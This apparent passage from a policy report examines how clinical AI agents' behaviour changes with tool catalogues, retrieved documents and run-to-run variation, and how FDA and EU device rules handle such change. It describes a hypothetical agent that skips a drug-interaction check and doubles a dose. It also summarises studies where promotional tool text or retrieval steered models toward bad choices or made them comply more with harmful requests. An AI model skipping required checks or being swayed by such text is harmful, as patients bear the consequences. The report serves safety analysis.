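# Regulating AI systems whose effective behaviour changes with the tools they select

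## How tool choice changes what an AI system does, and how device regulation handles change

An AI agent is an AI system that plans several steps and calls tools to carry them out, with little or no human approval between steps. A tool is any external software the agent can call, such as a search index, a dose calculator or a hospital's order-entry system. Research on agents for medicine has grown quickly. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found 557 studies published between January 2022 and July 2026. Most tested agents on benchmarks, simulations or old records rather than in patient care.

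Software that diagnoses or treats disease generally counts as a medical device, and most devices need an assessment before sale. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries out this assessment in the United States. In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) governs it, and the AI Act adds further duties for AI. These regimes approve a product as its manufacturer describes it and then control the changes the manufacturer makes. Agents fit this arrangement badly because their behaviour can change even when nobody has altered the model or released an update.

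### One run of an agent

*Building effective agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, describes most agents as little more than a language model using tools in a loop. A run starts when the surrounding software sends the model a single text containing standing instructions, the task and a description of every tool in the tool catalogue (the documented list of tools the agent may call). The model returns either an answer or a structured request that names a tool and the values to pass to it. If it returns a request, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends the text back to the model. The loop ends when the model returns an answer or refers a question to a person, or when the run reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds. A run's trajectory is the full record of its inputs, tool calls, results, intermediate steps and final action.

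Anthropic distinguishes agents from what it calls workflows. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the order of the steps in code, whereas in an agent the model's output sets the order, which can differ between runs.

An agent that adjusts medicines for people with heart failure might have four tools. A retrieval tool fetches passages from treatment guidelines while the system runs and adds them to what the model reads. An interaction checker compares a proposed drug with the patient's other medicines, a dose calculator works out a safe dose from kidney function, and an order-entry tool sends the prescription. Suppose a patient takes 25 mg of spironolactone a day, and the agent's task is to review the dose. The agent retrieves a guideline passage that supports 50 mg if kidney function and potassium allow it. It calls the dose calculator, which does not flag the higher dose. It then calls the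 interaction checker, which returns a warning that another doctor has just prescribed the antibiotic trimethoprim and that the two drugs together can raise potassium to a dangerous level. The agent leaves the dose alone and alerts the clinic. In a second run with the same model and patient, the agent skips the interaction checker, goes straight from the calculator to order entry, and doubles the dose.

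ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research, opened a competition in January 2026 for an agent that manages cardiovascular disease. *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (ARPA-H, 2026) calls for a system that connects to patients' records and wearable sensors and autonomously changes existing prescriptions for heart failure and other conditions. Bidders must design it as a medical device and seek FDA authorisation. ARPA-H says it has since chosen three teams to build the agent in a four-year programme worth $62.7 million, and that they must submit an authorisation package within 24 months of the contract award.

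### What the behaviour depends on, and who controls it

Six things shape what the heart-failure agent does in a given run, and they answer to different people.

| Source of behaviour | In the heart-failure agent | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that selects each call | The model's supplier; the agent's maker picks a version while the supplier offers it |
| Instructions | "Check kidney function before any increase" | The agent's maker, sometimes with additions by the hospital |
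| Tool catalogue | The four tools and their descriptions | The maker, or an outside party if the agent loads its tool list from a server |
| Contents behind the tools | Guideline text, interaction data, dosing formula, the hospital's drug list | Guideline bodies, database vendors, the hospital |
| Stored memory | Notes kept from earlier contacts with the patient | The maker sets the rules; the contents build up in use |
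| Chance | Random variation in the model's output | Nobody fully; settings can narrow it |

The model usually comes from another company. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents, nearly all of which rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of foundation models, the large general models on which developers build agents. ARPA-H's competition excludes bids to develop a foundation model from scratch. The FDA has dealt with bought-in software for a long time. A manufacturer that uses such software generally gives up control of its life cycle but remains responsible for the safety of the device. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing paper for its advisers, repeats this rule for foundation models.

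Tool descriptions affect what an AI system does because the model reads them to select a tool. While building a coding agent, Anthropic found that the model made mistakes with a tool that accepted relative file paths once the agent had moved to another folder. The engineers changed only the tool, making it require absolute paths, and the mistakes stopped. This example comes from a developer's own account of programming work, so it gives no error rate for medicine, but the mechanism is not specific to programming.

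Outside parties can also change a catalogue. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, 20 support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. According to the protocol's documentation, a tool server can alter its list of tools while agents are connected and then notify them. A manufacturer can prevent this by fixing the list, but keeping the contents behind each tool unchanged is harder. If a vendor reclassifies the spironolactone–trimethoprim interaction from "severe" to "moderate", the interaction checker keeps the same name, description and format, but the agent may now place an order that it would previously have withheld.

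According to Fan and colleagues, a medical agent's reliability depends on whether it chooses the right tool, whether it reads the tool's output correctly and how well the tool itself performs. The agent's maker can test the first two before sale, at least in part, but the third may be the responsibility of a vendor who doesn't know about the agent.

Divided control complicates responsibility. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the supplier of the model, the provider who places the agent on the market under its own name, and the deployer who uses it. EU law gives each of them separate duties, but in practice they may know little about each other's part. For example, HubSpot's Breeze, a business product in the index, lets customers configure their own agents. Staufer and colleagues describe the result as a joint product in which neither side fully controls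 or sees what the other contributed. Their index leaves out specialised products and relies on public information, and a medical device manufacturer would normally bind its suppliers with tighter contracts than an office-software company does. Even so, *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) points out that harm can arise from long trajectories, stored memory and third-party components that no single party designed or controlled from end to end, and contracts only partly solve that problem.

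Random variation makes these changes harder to detect. The FDA's briefing paper acknowledges that generative AI products can give different outputs for the same input. Suppose the heart-failure agent calls the interaction checker in 95 of 100 test runs in March and in 90 of 100 in June. Random variation alone could easily produce that gap, but so could a change in a tool description. Engineers call a change over time in a system's behaviour or performance "drift", whatever its cause. Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider cannot tell drift from ordinary variation unless it keeps dated versions of the tool catalogue, the memory and the rules that bind the agent, in a form that lets it replay old runs.

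### Why nobody can test every path

An agent that has four tools and makes six calls has four options at each step. The number of ordered sequences of calls is therefore 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 4^6 = 4,096. A fifth tool, perhaps one that reads a home blood-pressure monitor, raises the number to 5^6 = 15,625. Of these, 11,529 include at least one call to the new tool, so almost three quarters of the possible sequences did not exist when the manufacturer tested the version with four tools. (Runs may also stop early. With all runs of one to six calls included, the totals are 5,460 and 19,530.)

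These figures are an upper bound on the number of sequences, not a count of distinct clinical outcomes. Many sequences will never occur in practice, and many others end in the same prescription, since it often makes no difference whether the agent checks interactions before or after it calculates the dose. The count also leaves out much variation. For example, it treats two calls to the dose calculator as identical even if the agent enters the correct creatinine value in one and last year's value in the other, so the same sequence can end well for one patient and badly for another.

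A tester also cannot simply work down the list, because the model selects the sequence. To test a given sequence, the tester has to find patients and wordings that lead the model to select it, and then repeat each case often enough to allow for chance.

Ordinary software has the same problem in a milder form, and device regulators have long accepted less than complete testing. The FDA's guidance on software validation, which ComplianceOnline reproduces, states that the complexity of most software prevents exhaustive testing. Manufacturers instead write down what the software must do and test it against that document. The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* lists all inputs, outputs, functions and interfaces among the document's typical contents. A manufacturer could describe the heart-failure agent's four tools this way, but it would struggle to specify which tools the agent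 will call for which patient, because the purpose of using an agent is to leave that open. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, concludes that clinical evaluation has to cover the whole path from decision to action, whereas earlier evaluations could concentrate on a single output.

Developers can reduce the problem through design. If the order-entry tool rejects any order unless the same run already contains results from both the dose calculator and the interaction checker, the dangerous second run in the spironolactone example becomes impossible, and the tester can concentrate on that gate. According to ARPA-H, Updoc, one of the teams in its programme, has chosen a design of this sort, in which rules written by clinicians check every proposed action against approved protocols before the system carries it out. Such a gate stops bad orders, but it doesn't help when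 an agent never proposes a dose increase the patient needs, and it is only as good as the data that the calculator and the checker return.

### How device regulation handles change

Device regulation starts from what the manufacturer says the product is for, which US law calls the intended use and EU law the intended purpose. This determines whether the product counts as a device. Software that drafts a doctor's notes may not count, while software that changes prescriptions does. The FDA can also infer an intended use from a product's design or the circumstances of its distribution. The requirement has shaped the ARPA-H programme. Its manager, the cardiologist Haider Warraich, explained the focus on heart failure by saying that "you need an intended use for your technology", as BenefitsPRO's *The Trump administration seeks to authorize generative AI in high-risk clinical care* (2026) reported.

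Intended use also helps determine a device's risk class, which sets how much evidence the manufacturer must provide. In the United States, a high-risk device needs premarket approval. A device of low or moderate risk needs 510(k) clearance if a comparable device is already on the market, and De Novo classification if none is. The lowest-risk devices generally need no premarket review. In the EU, notified bodies, which are organisations designated by member states, assess most devices above the lowest class. Manufacturers assess the rest themselves.

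Assessors evaluate a particular version of a device, with its specification, test results and labelling. For AI devices, that version has so far contained a model that stays fixed after release. In November 2024 the FDA noted that it had not yet authorised any device with an "unlocked" model, one that continues to learn in use. The heart-failure agent's behaviour could still change with its model locked, because five of the six sources of that behaviour lie outside the model.

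After approval, the manufacturer has to judge each planned change and seek a new assessment if the change is large enough. The US system lets a manufacturer have some future changes authorised in advance, under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), and the AI Act attaches new duties to a "substantial modification". These rules work best when someone decides to make a change and it happens on a specific date. Nannini and colleagues trace the EU's general test for modified products to firmware updates and software patches. They regard its poor fit with continuously changing systems as the deepest structural tension in the current framework.

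The last safeguard is post-market surveillance, which means collecting and acting on evidence about a product after it is in use. It matters more for agents than for most devices because, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) observes, a single evaluation before deployment soon goes out of date when models, tools and data keep changing. The paper recommends a fresh evaluation whenever a tool's interface changes, but a manufacturer can act only on changes it hears about. An unannounced revision of an interaction database would not trigger an evaluation, and patients are poorly placed to notice the effect. In February 2026 the UK's device regulator, the MHRA, held a workshop on products built on language models. Participants doubted that lay users would recognise a device operating outside its purpose (*Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*).

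The whole sequence rests on the assumption that a sufficiently exact description of a product also fixes what the product does, which was true of older devices. The MHRA acknowledges in its report that a manufacturer's intent does not always determine what a language model produces. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) traces the difficulty to approval procedures that suit a "frozen artifact". That paper is mainly about agents that retrain themselves, but the heart-failure agent raises the same question even with every model weight frozen. Suppose a regulator approves it in January, with its model, instructions and four tools on file, and the vendor of the interaction database revises the data every week. It is then unclear whether the agent that adjusts a patient's medicines in June is still the product that the regulator assessed. If it is, the approval covers behaviour that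 nobody has tested. Otherwise, the manufacturer would need a new assessment almost every week, for changes that it did not make and may not know about.

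## Experiments on how tools and retrieved documents change an agent's behaviour

Since 2025, several research groups have tested how an agent's behaviour changes when the model stays fixed and one thing around it varies, such as the order of the tool list, the wording of a description or access to a collection of documents. Most of the experiments on tool choice use everyday software tasks, such as sending an email or looking up the weather. The clinical experiments usually compare a model that has tools with the same model without them, and they rarely replace one tool with another. They therefore provide mostly indirect evidence about the change that matters most to a device regulator, which is when a vendor revises a clinical tool or the device manufacturer swaps it for another.

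### Which tool the model calls

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered models two copies of the same tool, so any preference had to come from something other than the tool's merit. On cases from a public benchmark of tool use, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used the first-listed copy correctly 80.2% of the time and the second 13.6% of the time. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the figures were 76.7% and 0%.

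Newer models show the same weakness. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data on two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini. When two tools had identical listings, both models chose the first roughly 86% of the time and the second 14%, a gap of 72 percentage points. In Wang's earlier exploratory trials, OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, also strongly favoured the first tool, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it only 21% of the time. A manufacturer that switched its agent between these last two models could therefore reverse which of two equivalent tools the agent usually calls, without changing the tool catalogue.

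Real tools that do the same job differ in more than position. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, took ten groups of five interchangeable services from an online marketplace, for example five weather services, and wrote 100 requests for each group. They gave every request to seven models five times, rotating the list so that each service stood at the top once. To measure bias they compared each service's share of the calls, Pᵢ, with an even split:

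δ = ½ × (|P₁ − 0.2| + |P₂ − 0.2| + … + |P₅ − 0.2|)

If a model sends 60% of requests to one of five services and 10% to each of the others, δ is ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.4, so 40% of the calls would have to move to make the shares even. Blankenstein and colleagues calculated δ separately for services and list positions, then averaged the two. The averages for the seven models ranged from 0.25 to 0.38. List position had little effect unless a model had no clear favourite among the services, in which case it became the main influence. Most of the models also favoured the same services. If agents choose clinical tools in the same way, an error in one popular database could reach agents from several manufacturers at once.

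Tool descriptions also strongly affect which tools an agent calls. Faghih and colleagues changed only a tool's description, not its function, and some versions drew more than ten times as many correct calls from GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B as the original did. GPT-4.1 solved 81.0% of the cases when the two tools' descriptions were identical and 78.9% after an edit that shifted its calls by a factor of seven, so an accuracy score would barely have shown that the model had switched tools. The switch was harmless here because the tools were copies, but two drug-interaction databases may disagree about which combinations deserve a warning.

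Which tool a model will choose is hard to predict from the tools' descriptions. In the marketplace experiment, the best predictor was how closely a description matched the request in meaning. Even so, a regression on seven features of the tools, including the length and readability of their descriptions, explained less than 40% of the variation in how often models chose each service.

The most recent experiment, *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026), directly compares the parts of a tool's listing. In August and September 2026, Li and colleagues tested five current models: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. They used five tasks with 50 requests each and changed one element at a time: the name of the server that hosts the tool, the tool's name, its description, or its parameters (the input fields it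 accepts). They also counted 78 different sets of parameters among 169 email tools named "send_email".

They separated the effect of a change from the effect of position with a standard model of choice:

probability of choosing tool i = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ)

Here xᵢ is 1 if tool i has the altered element and 0 otherwise, β is the strength of that element, and γᵢ is the advantage of being in position i. If position gives neither tool an advantage, the odds of an altered tool being chosen over an unaltered one are exp(β) to 1. Among the statistically clear results, the median size of β was 3.82 for parameters and 1.48 for server names, which correspond to odds of about 46 to 1 and 4 to 1. Tool names rarely mattered. When two tools for placing an order differed only in their names, all five models chose the first one in 92% to 100% of trials.

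Small changes in the wording of a tool's parameters could greatly change how often an agent called it. When Li and colleagues renamed the field for an email's recipient so that it seemed to call for an ID number, the tool's share of calls fell to between 1% and 10%. Using a plain synonym instead left the share between 35% and 51%. Adding the same explanation of the field to both tools removed the drop. If the vendor of a dose calculator changed its field names in an update, an agent with a second calculator available might largely stop calling the first, even though the arithmetic was the same.

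These preferences matter less when one tool is plainly better for the job. Li and colleagues included requests to copy a third person into an email, which only one of the two tools could do. All five models chose that tool every time, even when it was listed second. But when that tool also had the misleading recipient field, three of the models chose it in only 53% to 67% of trials.

In Wang's experiments, neither GPT-5.4 model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, but both sometimes chose one whose numeric limit was too small for the task. Promotional text on the inadequate tool raised the rate of such errors from 16% to 51% for nano and from 0% to 21% for mini. The errors were concentrated in cases where the model had to convert units or the shortfall was small. When the listings gave their limits as separate data fields, with no sales text, nano chose the capable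 tool in 88% of trials, compared with 49% when the limits and sales text appeared together in prose. Wang distinguished between the kinds of limit after seeing the data, and the distinction rests on only four applications for nano and two for mini. Wang calls even the preregistered findings provisional until raters have finished checking the phrases. The pattern still deserves attention in medicine because clinical tools have many numeric limits. For example, a dose calculator might be valid only above a certain filtration rate in millilitres per minute, while the patient's record gives creatinine in micromoles per litre.

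A longer list also makes the right tool harder to find. *HumanMCP* (2026) tested three small, older models and found that accuracy fell by about ten points as the list grew from 10 tools to 100. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell 10.2 points from 98.4%. Length can matter even when lists are short. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1% of the time when software adjusted the length of the list to the request, and 87.1% when it always saw five tools. The gap was wider, 76.8% against 60.9%, when the search software had found the right tool but not ranked it first. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, also found that accuracy fell sharply as the number of tools rose, but its tasks with more tools were also harder, so the benchmark cannot separate the two causes.

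These figures don't apply directly to the heart-failure agent, because its four tools do different jobs and so don't compete as the weather services do. Two tools would compete if a hospital added its own interaction checker beside the manufacturer's. The experiments also provide little evidence about the failure in the spironolactone example, where the agent skipped a check, because Wang required the model to call exactly one tool, and Li and colleagues left out the few trials in which it called none. Both studies ended once the model chose a tool, so it never saw a result that might have led it to correct itself.

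### What tools add to clinical answers

In *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025) connected GPT-4 to tools that measure tumours on scans, detect mutations from microscope slides, search the literature, consult a cancer-gene database and do arithmetic. They also gave it about 6,800 medical documents to search. They wrote 20 simulated cases, mostly of gastrointestinal cancer, and listed 109 statements that a complete set of answers should contain. GPT-4 supplied 30.3% of these statements on its own and 87.2% with the tools and documents.

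Very few changes to a model would produce a gain that large, and here the model did not change. But the comparison doesn't show which tool was responsible, because Ferber and colleagues added all the tools and the document search together. Part of the benefit must come from access to information, since the scans and slides held facts that GPT-4 could not otherwise reach. When the model refused to handle medical images, the researchers discarded the run and started again, so the score covers only completed runs. A later review, *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, concludes that the study demonstrates technical feasibility but not clinical effectiveness, which seems right given that it used 20 invented patients.

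In the same paper, Ferber and colleagues also gave the tools to two open models. The cases required 64 tool calls. GPT-4 completed 56 (87.5%) and omitted the other eight. Llama-3 70B completed 39.1% and Mixtral 8x7B only 7.8%; both often failed because they supplied invalid inputs. Llama also made 62 unnecessary calls that failed, some on tumour locations it had invented. All three models are now old, and current ones call tools far more reliably. But the comparison shows that the benefit depended on the particular pairing of model and tools, so evidence that a tool helps one model is weak evidence that it will help another.

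*Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, a review, describes a narrower test by Goodell and colleagues, on clinical calculations such as risk scores. Purpose-built calculators reduced wrong answers from 88% to 16% for agents based on Llama models and from 64% to 4.8% for agents based on GPT models. They also did better than letting the model look up the formula or write its own code. Goodell and colleagues compared different tools for the same job, which makes their study closer than most to the regulator's case. Suppose a manufacturer replaced the heart-failure agent's dose calculator with a general code-writing tool. The manufacturer could truthfully say that both versions "calculate doses", but on this evidence the second would make more errors.

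By 2026 clinical agents could take many more actions. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRA, an agent that works inside a simulated hospital record system. Its 11 tools let it choose among more than 85,000 tests, drugs, procedures and other options. The test cases came from real emergency department records, and a second AI system played the patient. On 311 cases MIRA reached the correct diagnosis 87.8% of the time, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians using the same interface. A physician reviewed 468 of MIRA's prescriptions for 56 patients and judged 97.6% of the doses correct.

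Ferber and colleagues tested whether MIRA stayed accurate when they altered the simulated patient, for instance by changing the patient's sex or having the patient speak only German or French. Accuracy fell by 1.2 to 10 points. The largest fall, from changing the patient's sex, was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for testing six alterations. They did not vary MIRA's tools in this way in their main comparisons. They suggest that adding a literature search like the one in AMIE, another medical agent, might close some of the remaining gaps in treatment. It may, but we can't tell from MIRA's results with 11 tools how it would perform with a twelfth.

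The earlier oncology paper presents easy updating as an advantage of the approach. A developer can update the agent's knowledge by replacing documents in the database, without changing the model. This benefits hospitals because cancer guidelines change often. Regulators, however, face a product whose easiest part to alter also accounts for a large share of its measured performance.

### What retrieved documents do to safety

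Retrieval usually makes answers more accurate and easier to check, but it does so imperfectly. Of the oncology agent's 257 citations, 194 supported the statement they were attached to, 59 were irrelevant and four contradicted it. Fetching more documents is not a remedy either. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) reports that a system fetching 100 items was almost certain to include a relevant document, but its accuracy was 10 to 16 points lower than when it fetched far fewer.

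Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and then measure how often they refuse, generally without any retrieved text. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) compared eleven models with and without retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They found that retrieval can make a model less safe and change the kinds of unsafe output it produces. This happened even when a model that was safe on its own received safe documents, so filtering bad documents out of a collection would not be enough to prevent it.

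Two other studies extend the result to agents. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025), models with broader access to outside sources refused fewer unsafe requests and produced more biased and harmful content, and access to the open web had the strongest effect. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) found that retrieving even pages written to promote safety could make a model more likely to comply with a harmful request than retrieving nothing. This increase was larger when handling the request involved a tool call than when the text was only in the model's context. Several defences reduced the effect, but none removed it.

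These experiments use requests that a model ought to refuse, which a prescribing agent will seldom meet. None of them tests whether retrieval makes a model more willing to order a dangerous dose, and a curated set of heart-failure guidelines is very different from the open web. Still, the findings matter for a manufacturer that relies on its supplier's safety results. A foundation model's supplier may publish thorough results, but they describe the model without the manufacturer's documents, and An and colleagues found that the combination can be less safe than either part alone. They also found that existing methods of probing for unsafe behaviour work less well once retrieval is present, so a manufacturer that reused the supplier's tests could get a reassuring result because the tests missed unsafe behaviour. The manufacturer, which is responsible for the device's safety, would have to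 run its own tests with the actual documents in place.

### The same case, run again

The experiments so far compare averages over many runs, but a patient gets one run at a time, and the next run on the same facts may proceed differently.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much the paths differ between runs. Six models (four from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B) attempted each of 19 office tasks ten times, which gave 1,140 trajectories. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any difference between runs came from the model. Yagubyan left the models' randomness setting at 1.0, the default for most providers.

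Yagubyan measured the similarity of two runs by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence of tool names into the other, dividing that count by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracting the result from 1. For example, the heart-failure agent called guideline search, dose calculator and interaction checker in its first run, and guideline search, dose calculator and order entry in its second. The sequences differ by one replacement out of three calls, so their similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67.

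Across all tasks and models, the average similarity was 0.87. The values that models passed to the tools, such as dates and search terms, were less consistent, averaging 0.69 on a comparable scale and only 0.52 when the request was vague. The final wording matched exactly in fewer than 5% of comparisons. When two runs of a task diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time. Yagubyan also cites earlier work by Mehta and colleagues, who found that agents answering questions by searching produced between 2.0 and 4.2 distinct sequences of actions in every ten runs.

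Agents succeeded more often when they behaved more consistently. When the similarity for a given model and task was at least 0.90, the agent completed the task correctly in 90.2% of runs, compared with 61.2% when it was lower. A hard or vague task can lower both similarity and success, which may explain the link. Differences in the values passed to tools had no clear relation to success, and Yagubyan calls them benign. That is probably true for office work, where "Alice" and "alice" find the same contact, but it would be unsafe to assume for a dose calculator, where last year's creatinine and this morning's are both valid inputs and only one is right. An average similarity of 0.87 also doesn't show which calls differ, so an agent that varies the order of two harmless searches can score lower than one that occasionally leaves out the interaction check.

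Ferber and colleagues repeated their oncology cases with patients of different age, sex and origin, and found that performance varied mainly with the number of tools a case required. A case that needs more tools gives the agent more chances to go wrong. If an agent makes each necessary call with a probability of 87.5%, the rate in their study, and its omissions are independent, it makes all the calls in a three-call case 67% of the time (0.875³) and in a five-call case 51% of the time (0.875⁵).

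Agents with the same success rate can therefore behave very differently. For example, two agents that each attempt 100 cases ten times would both score 90% if Agent A were right in nine of its ten runs on every case and Agent B were always right on 90 cases and always wrong on the other ten.

| Number of cases (out of 100) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on a single run | about 90 | 90 |
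| Right at least once in ten runs | almost 100 | 90 |
| Right in all ten runs | about 35 | 90 |

The figure of 35 comes from 0.9¹⁰, which is 0.349. A test that runs each case once cannot tell the two agents apart, and one that counts the best of ten attempts makes A look better, although B is far easier to regulate. B fails on the same ten patients every time, so a tester can find them, work out what they have in common and exclude such patients from the intended use, whereas A could fail on any patient. Occasional errors add up over time even when accuracy is high. If an agent reviews a patient's medicines every month and each review has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance of a year without a mistake is 0.99¹², or about 89%.

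Repeating a whole experiment can also reveal that a supplier has changed a model, as Blankenstein and colleagues discovered by accident. One model's choices varied unusually widely between their runs because the supplier had updated it without notice and without changing its address. They had to collect that model's results again.

Their proposed fix for biased tool choice shows that fairness to tool providers can conflict with consistency for patients. They had a smaller model list the tools able to handle a request, then picked one at random. This spreads calls fairly among marketplace services, but in a clinic it would mean that identical patients' cases were sometimes looked up in different databases. A manufacturer would do better to choose one database and stick to it.

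### What a test of one configuration can support

Suppose the manufacturer of the heart-failure agent submits a test on 300 simulated patients, each with a dangerous drug interaction, in which the agent called the interaction checker every time. A reviewer can say with 95% confidence that the agent omits the check in no more than about 1% of such cases, because an agent that omitted it 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of calling the checker for all 300 patients. If the test had covered only ten patients, the reviewer could have said with the same confidence only that the agent omits the check in no more than 26% of cases.

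That limit applies to cases like those in the test and to the exact arrangement tested: the model version, its settings, the tools and their order, the wording of every listing and the data behind each tool. The experiments on tool choice are a reason to include details that a device file might otherwise omit. A reviewer who reads only that the agent "has access to an interaction checker" does not know whether a second checker was listed above it, or what its input fields were called. Li and colleagues recommend measuring tool choice under varied orders. If the manufacturer shuffled the list and reworded the descriptions during the test, and the agent still made the call every time, the reviewer could extend the conclusion to that range of arrangements.

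The effects of a change outside the tested range are harder to predict. The studies show that some changes to tools can have large effects, but they provide no way to predict results for one set of tools from results for another. A reviewer also cannot assume that a tool that improved the average result will benefit every group of patients. The retrieval studies suggest repeating the safety tests when the system uses a new document collection. Earlier results on tool choice are of little use for a new foundation model, since models differ even in whether they prefer the first tool or the second.

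Manufacturers can retest, but detecting a small decline takes many runs. A manufacturer would need roughly 430 independent runs before the change and 430 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, a true fall from 95% to 90% in how often the agent calls the checker. Computer time for these runs is cheap, but judging whether each trajectory was clinically acceptable takes far longer, unless the question is as simple as whether a particular call took place.

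Published research gives reviewers limited help with this. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) sorted 262 papers on validating agents and related systems by their main concern. They placed 105 under behaviour and only 14 under whether evidence stays valid over time. One person did the screening, and the counts measure the amount of research, not its quality. In medicine, Fan and colleagues likewise found that researchers assess the reliability of an agent's process less consistently than its task performance.

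Mirto and colleagues argue that testers of agents should define how much variation is acceptable rather than expect exact repeats. For the heart-failure agent, that might mean allowing the guideline search and dose calculation in either order but forbidding a prescription without an interaction check. A gate in the order-entry tool could enforce that rule whichever tools the model selects, but it would not detect that the database vendor had removed a warning.

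## What US device law says about changes after clearance

If tests show that a new tool has altered an agent's behaviour, the manufacturer still has to work out whether it must go back to the regulator. In the United States, this depends first on whether the agent is a device. If it isn't, the FDA reviews neither the original version nor any later changes.

### When software is a device

US law defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article, including any component, part or accessory, that its maker intends to diagnose, treat or prevent disease or to affect the body's structure or function. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded several kinds of software from this definition. The exclusion that matters most for agents covers some clinical decision support software, which helps health professionals make decisions about a patient's care.

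Software must meet four conditions to qualify, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets them. The table shows how the conditions apply to two versions of the heart-failure agent, one that only advises a cardiologist and one that sends prescriptions itself.

| Condition | Agent that advises | Agent that prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| Does not analyse medical images, test signals or patterns of repeated measurements | Met if it reads only notes, laboratory results and single readings | Same |
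| Works with medical information about the patient, or sources such as guidelines | Met | Met |
| Supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | Met if it lists options; doubtful if it names only one | Not met, because it acts on its own decision |
| Lets the professional review the basis of the recommendation independently | Depends on how well it shows its inputs, sources and gaps | Not met, because nobody reviews the order first |

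The prescribing agent is therefore a device. Software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers is also a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some of that software.

The advising agent is harder to classify. The FDA's examples of exempt software include a program that shows health professionals the treatment options for heart failure according to disease stage and guidelines, provided they can review the basis for those options. But the FDA treats a program as a device if it predicts heart-failure hospitalisation from daily heart rate, blood pressure or other data from a wearable.

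An agent that names a single treatment, such as 50 mg of spironolactone, fails the third condition as the FDA reads it. In January 2026 the agency announced that it does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) calls the changes to the third condition major, whereas Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA kept its interpretation of the statute and only stopped enforcing it in these cases. Covington's account fits the text better. The software therefore remains a device in law, and the FDA could resume enforcement without action by Congress. Both firms note that the agency left "clinically appropriate" undefined.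 If a cardiologist thought it reasonable either to raise the spironolactone or to leave it alone, the enforcement policy would not cover an agent that offered only the increase.

The FDA also stopped treating time-critical decisions as a reason to fail the third condition, as the National Law Review reported. But urgency still counts under the fourth condition, so the change is smaller than it seems. The FDA reasons that a professional in a hurry has too little time to check the basis of a recommendation and is more likely to follow it uncritically. The new policy can benefit a program that estimates a patient's long-term cardiovascular risk, but not one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

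A change of tools can turn an exempt agent into a regulated device. A single blood-pressure result counts as medical information, but the FDA regards repeated measurements from a sensor as a pattern, and software that analyses patterns is a device. (The agency acknowledges a continuum and places an average of daily steps on the exempt side.) If the manufacturer gave the advising agent a tool that analyses continuous readings from a wearable, the agent would probably become a device even if it rarely called the tool, because device status depends on what the manufacturer intends the software to do. Replacing a fixed collection of guidelines with an open web search could also end the exemption, because the FDA expects exempt software to rely on well-understood and accepted sources, and web results may not qualify.

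The interaction checker is exempt on its own, because the FDA lists alerts about drug interactions among the functions that are not devices. The agency also wants makers to keep the underlying information up to date. Once the checker sends its results to a prescribing agent, no professional sees them and the reason for the exemption disappears. The FDA could then treat the checker as a component of the agent or, if it remained exempt, consider its effect on the agent's safety. But the checker's vendor may have designed it for the exempt market, without the controls on changes that a device manufacturer must have.

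### The premarket routes and the ordinary rule for changes

Most devices that need review go through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any technological differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Premarket approval, the route for high-risk devices, requires reasonable assurance that the device itself is safe and effective.

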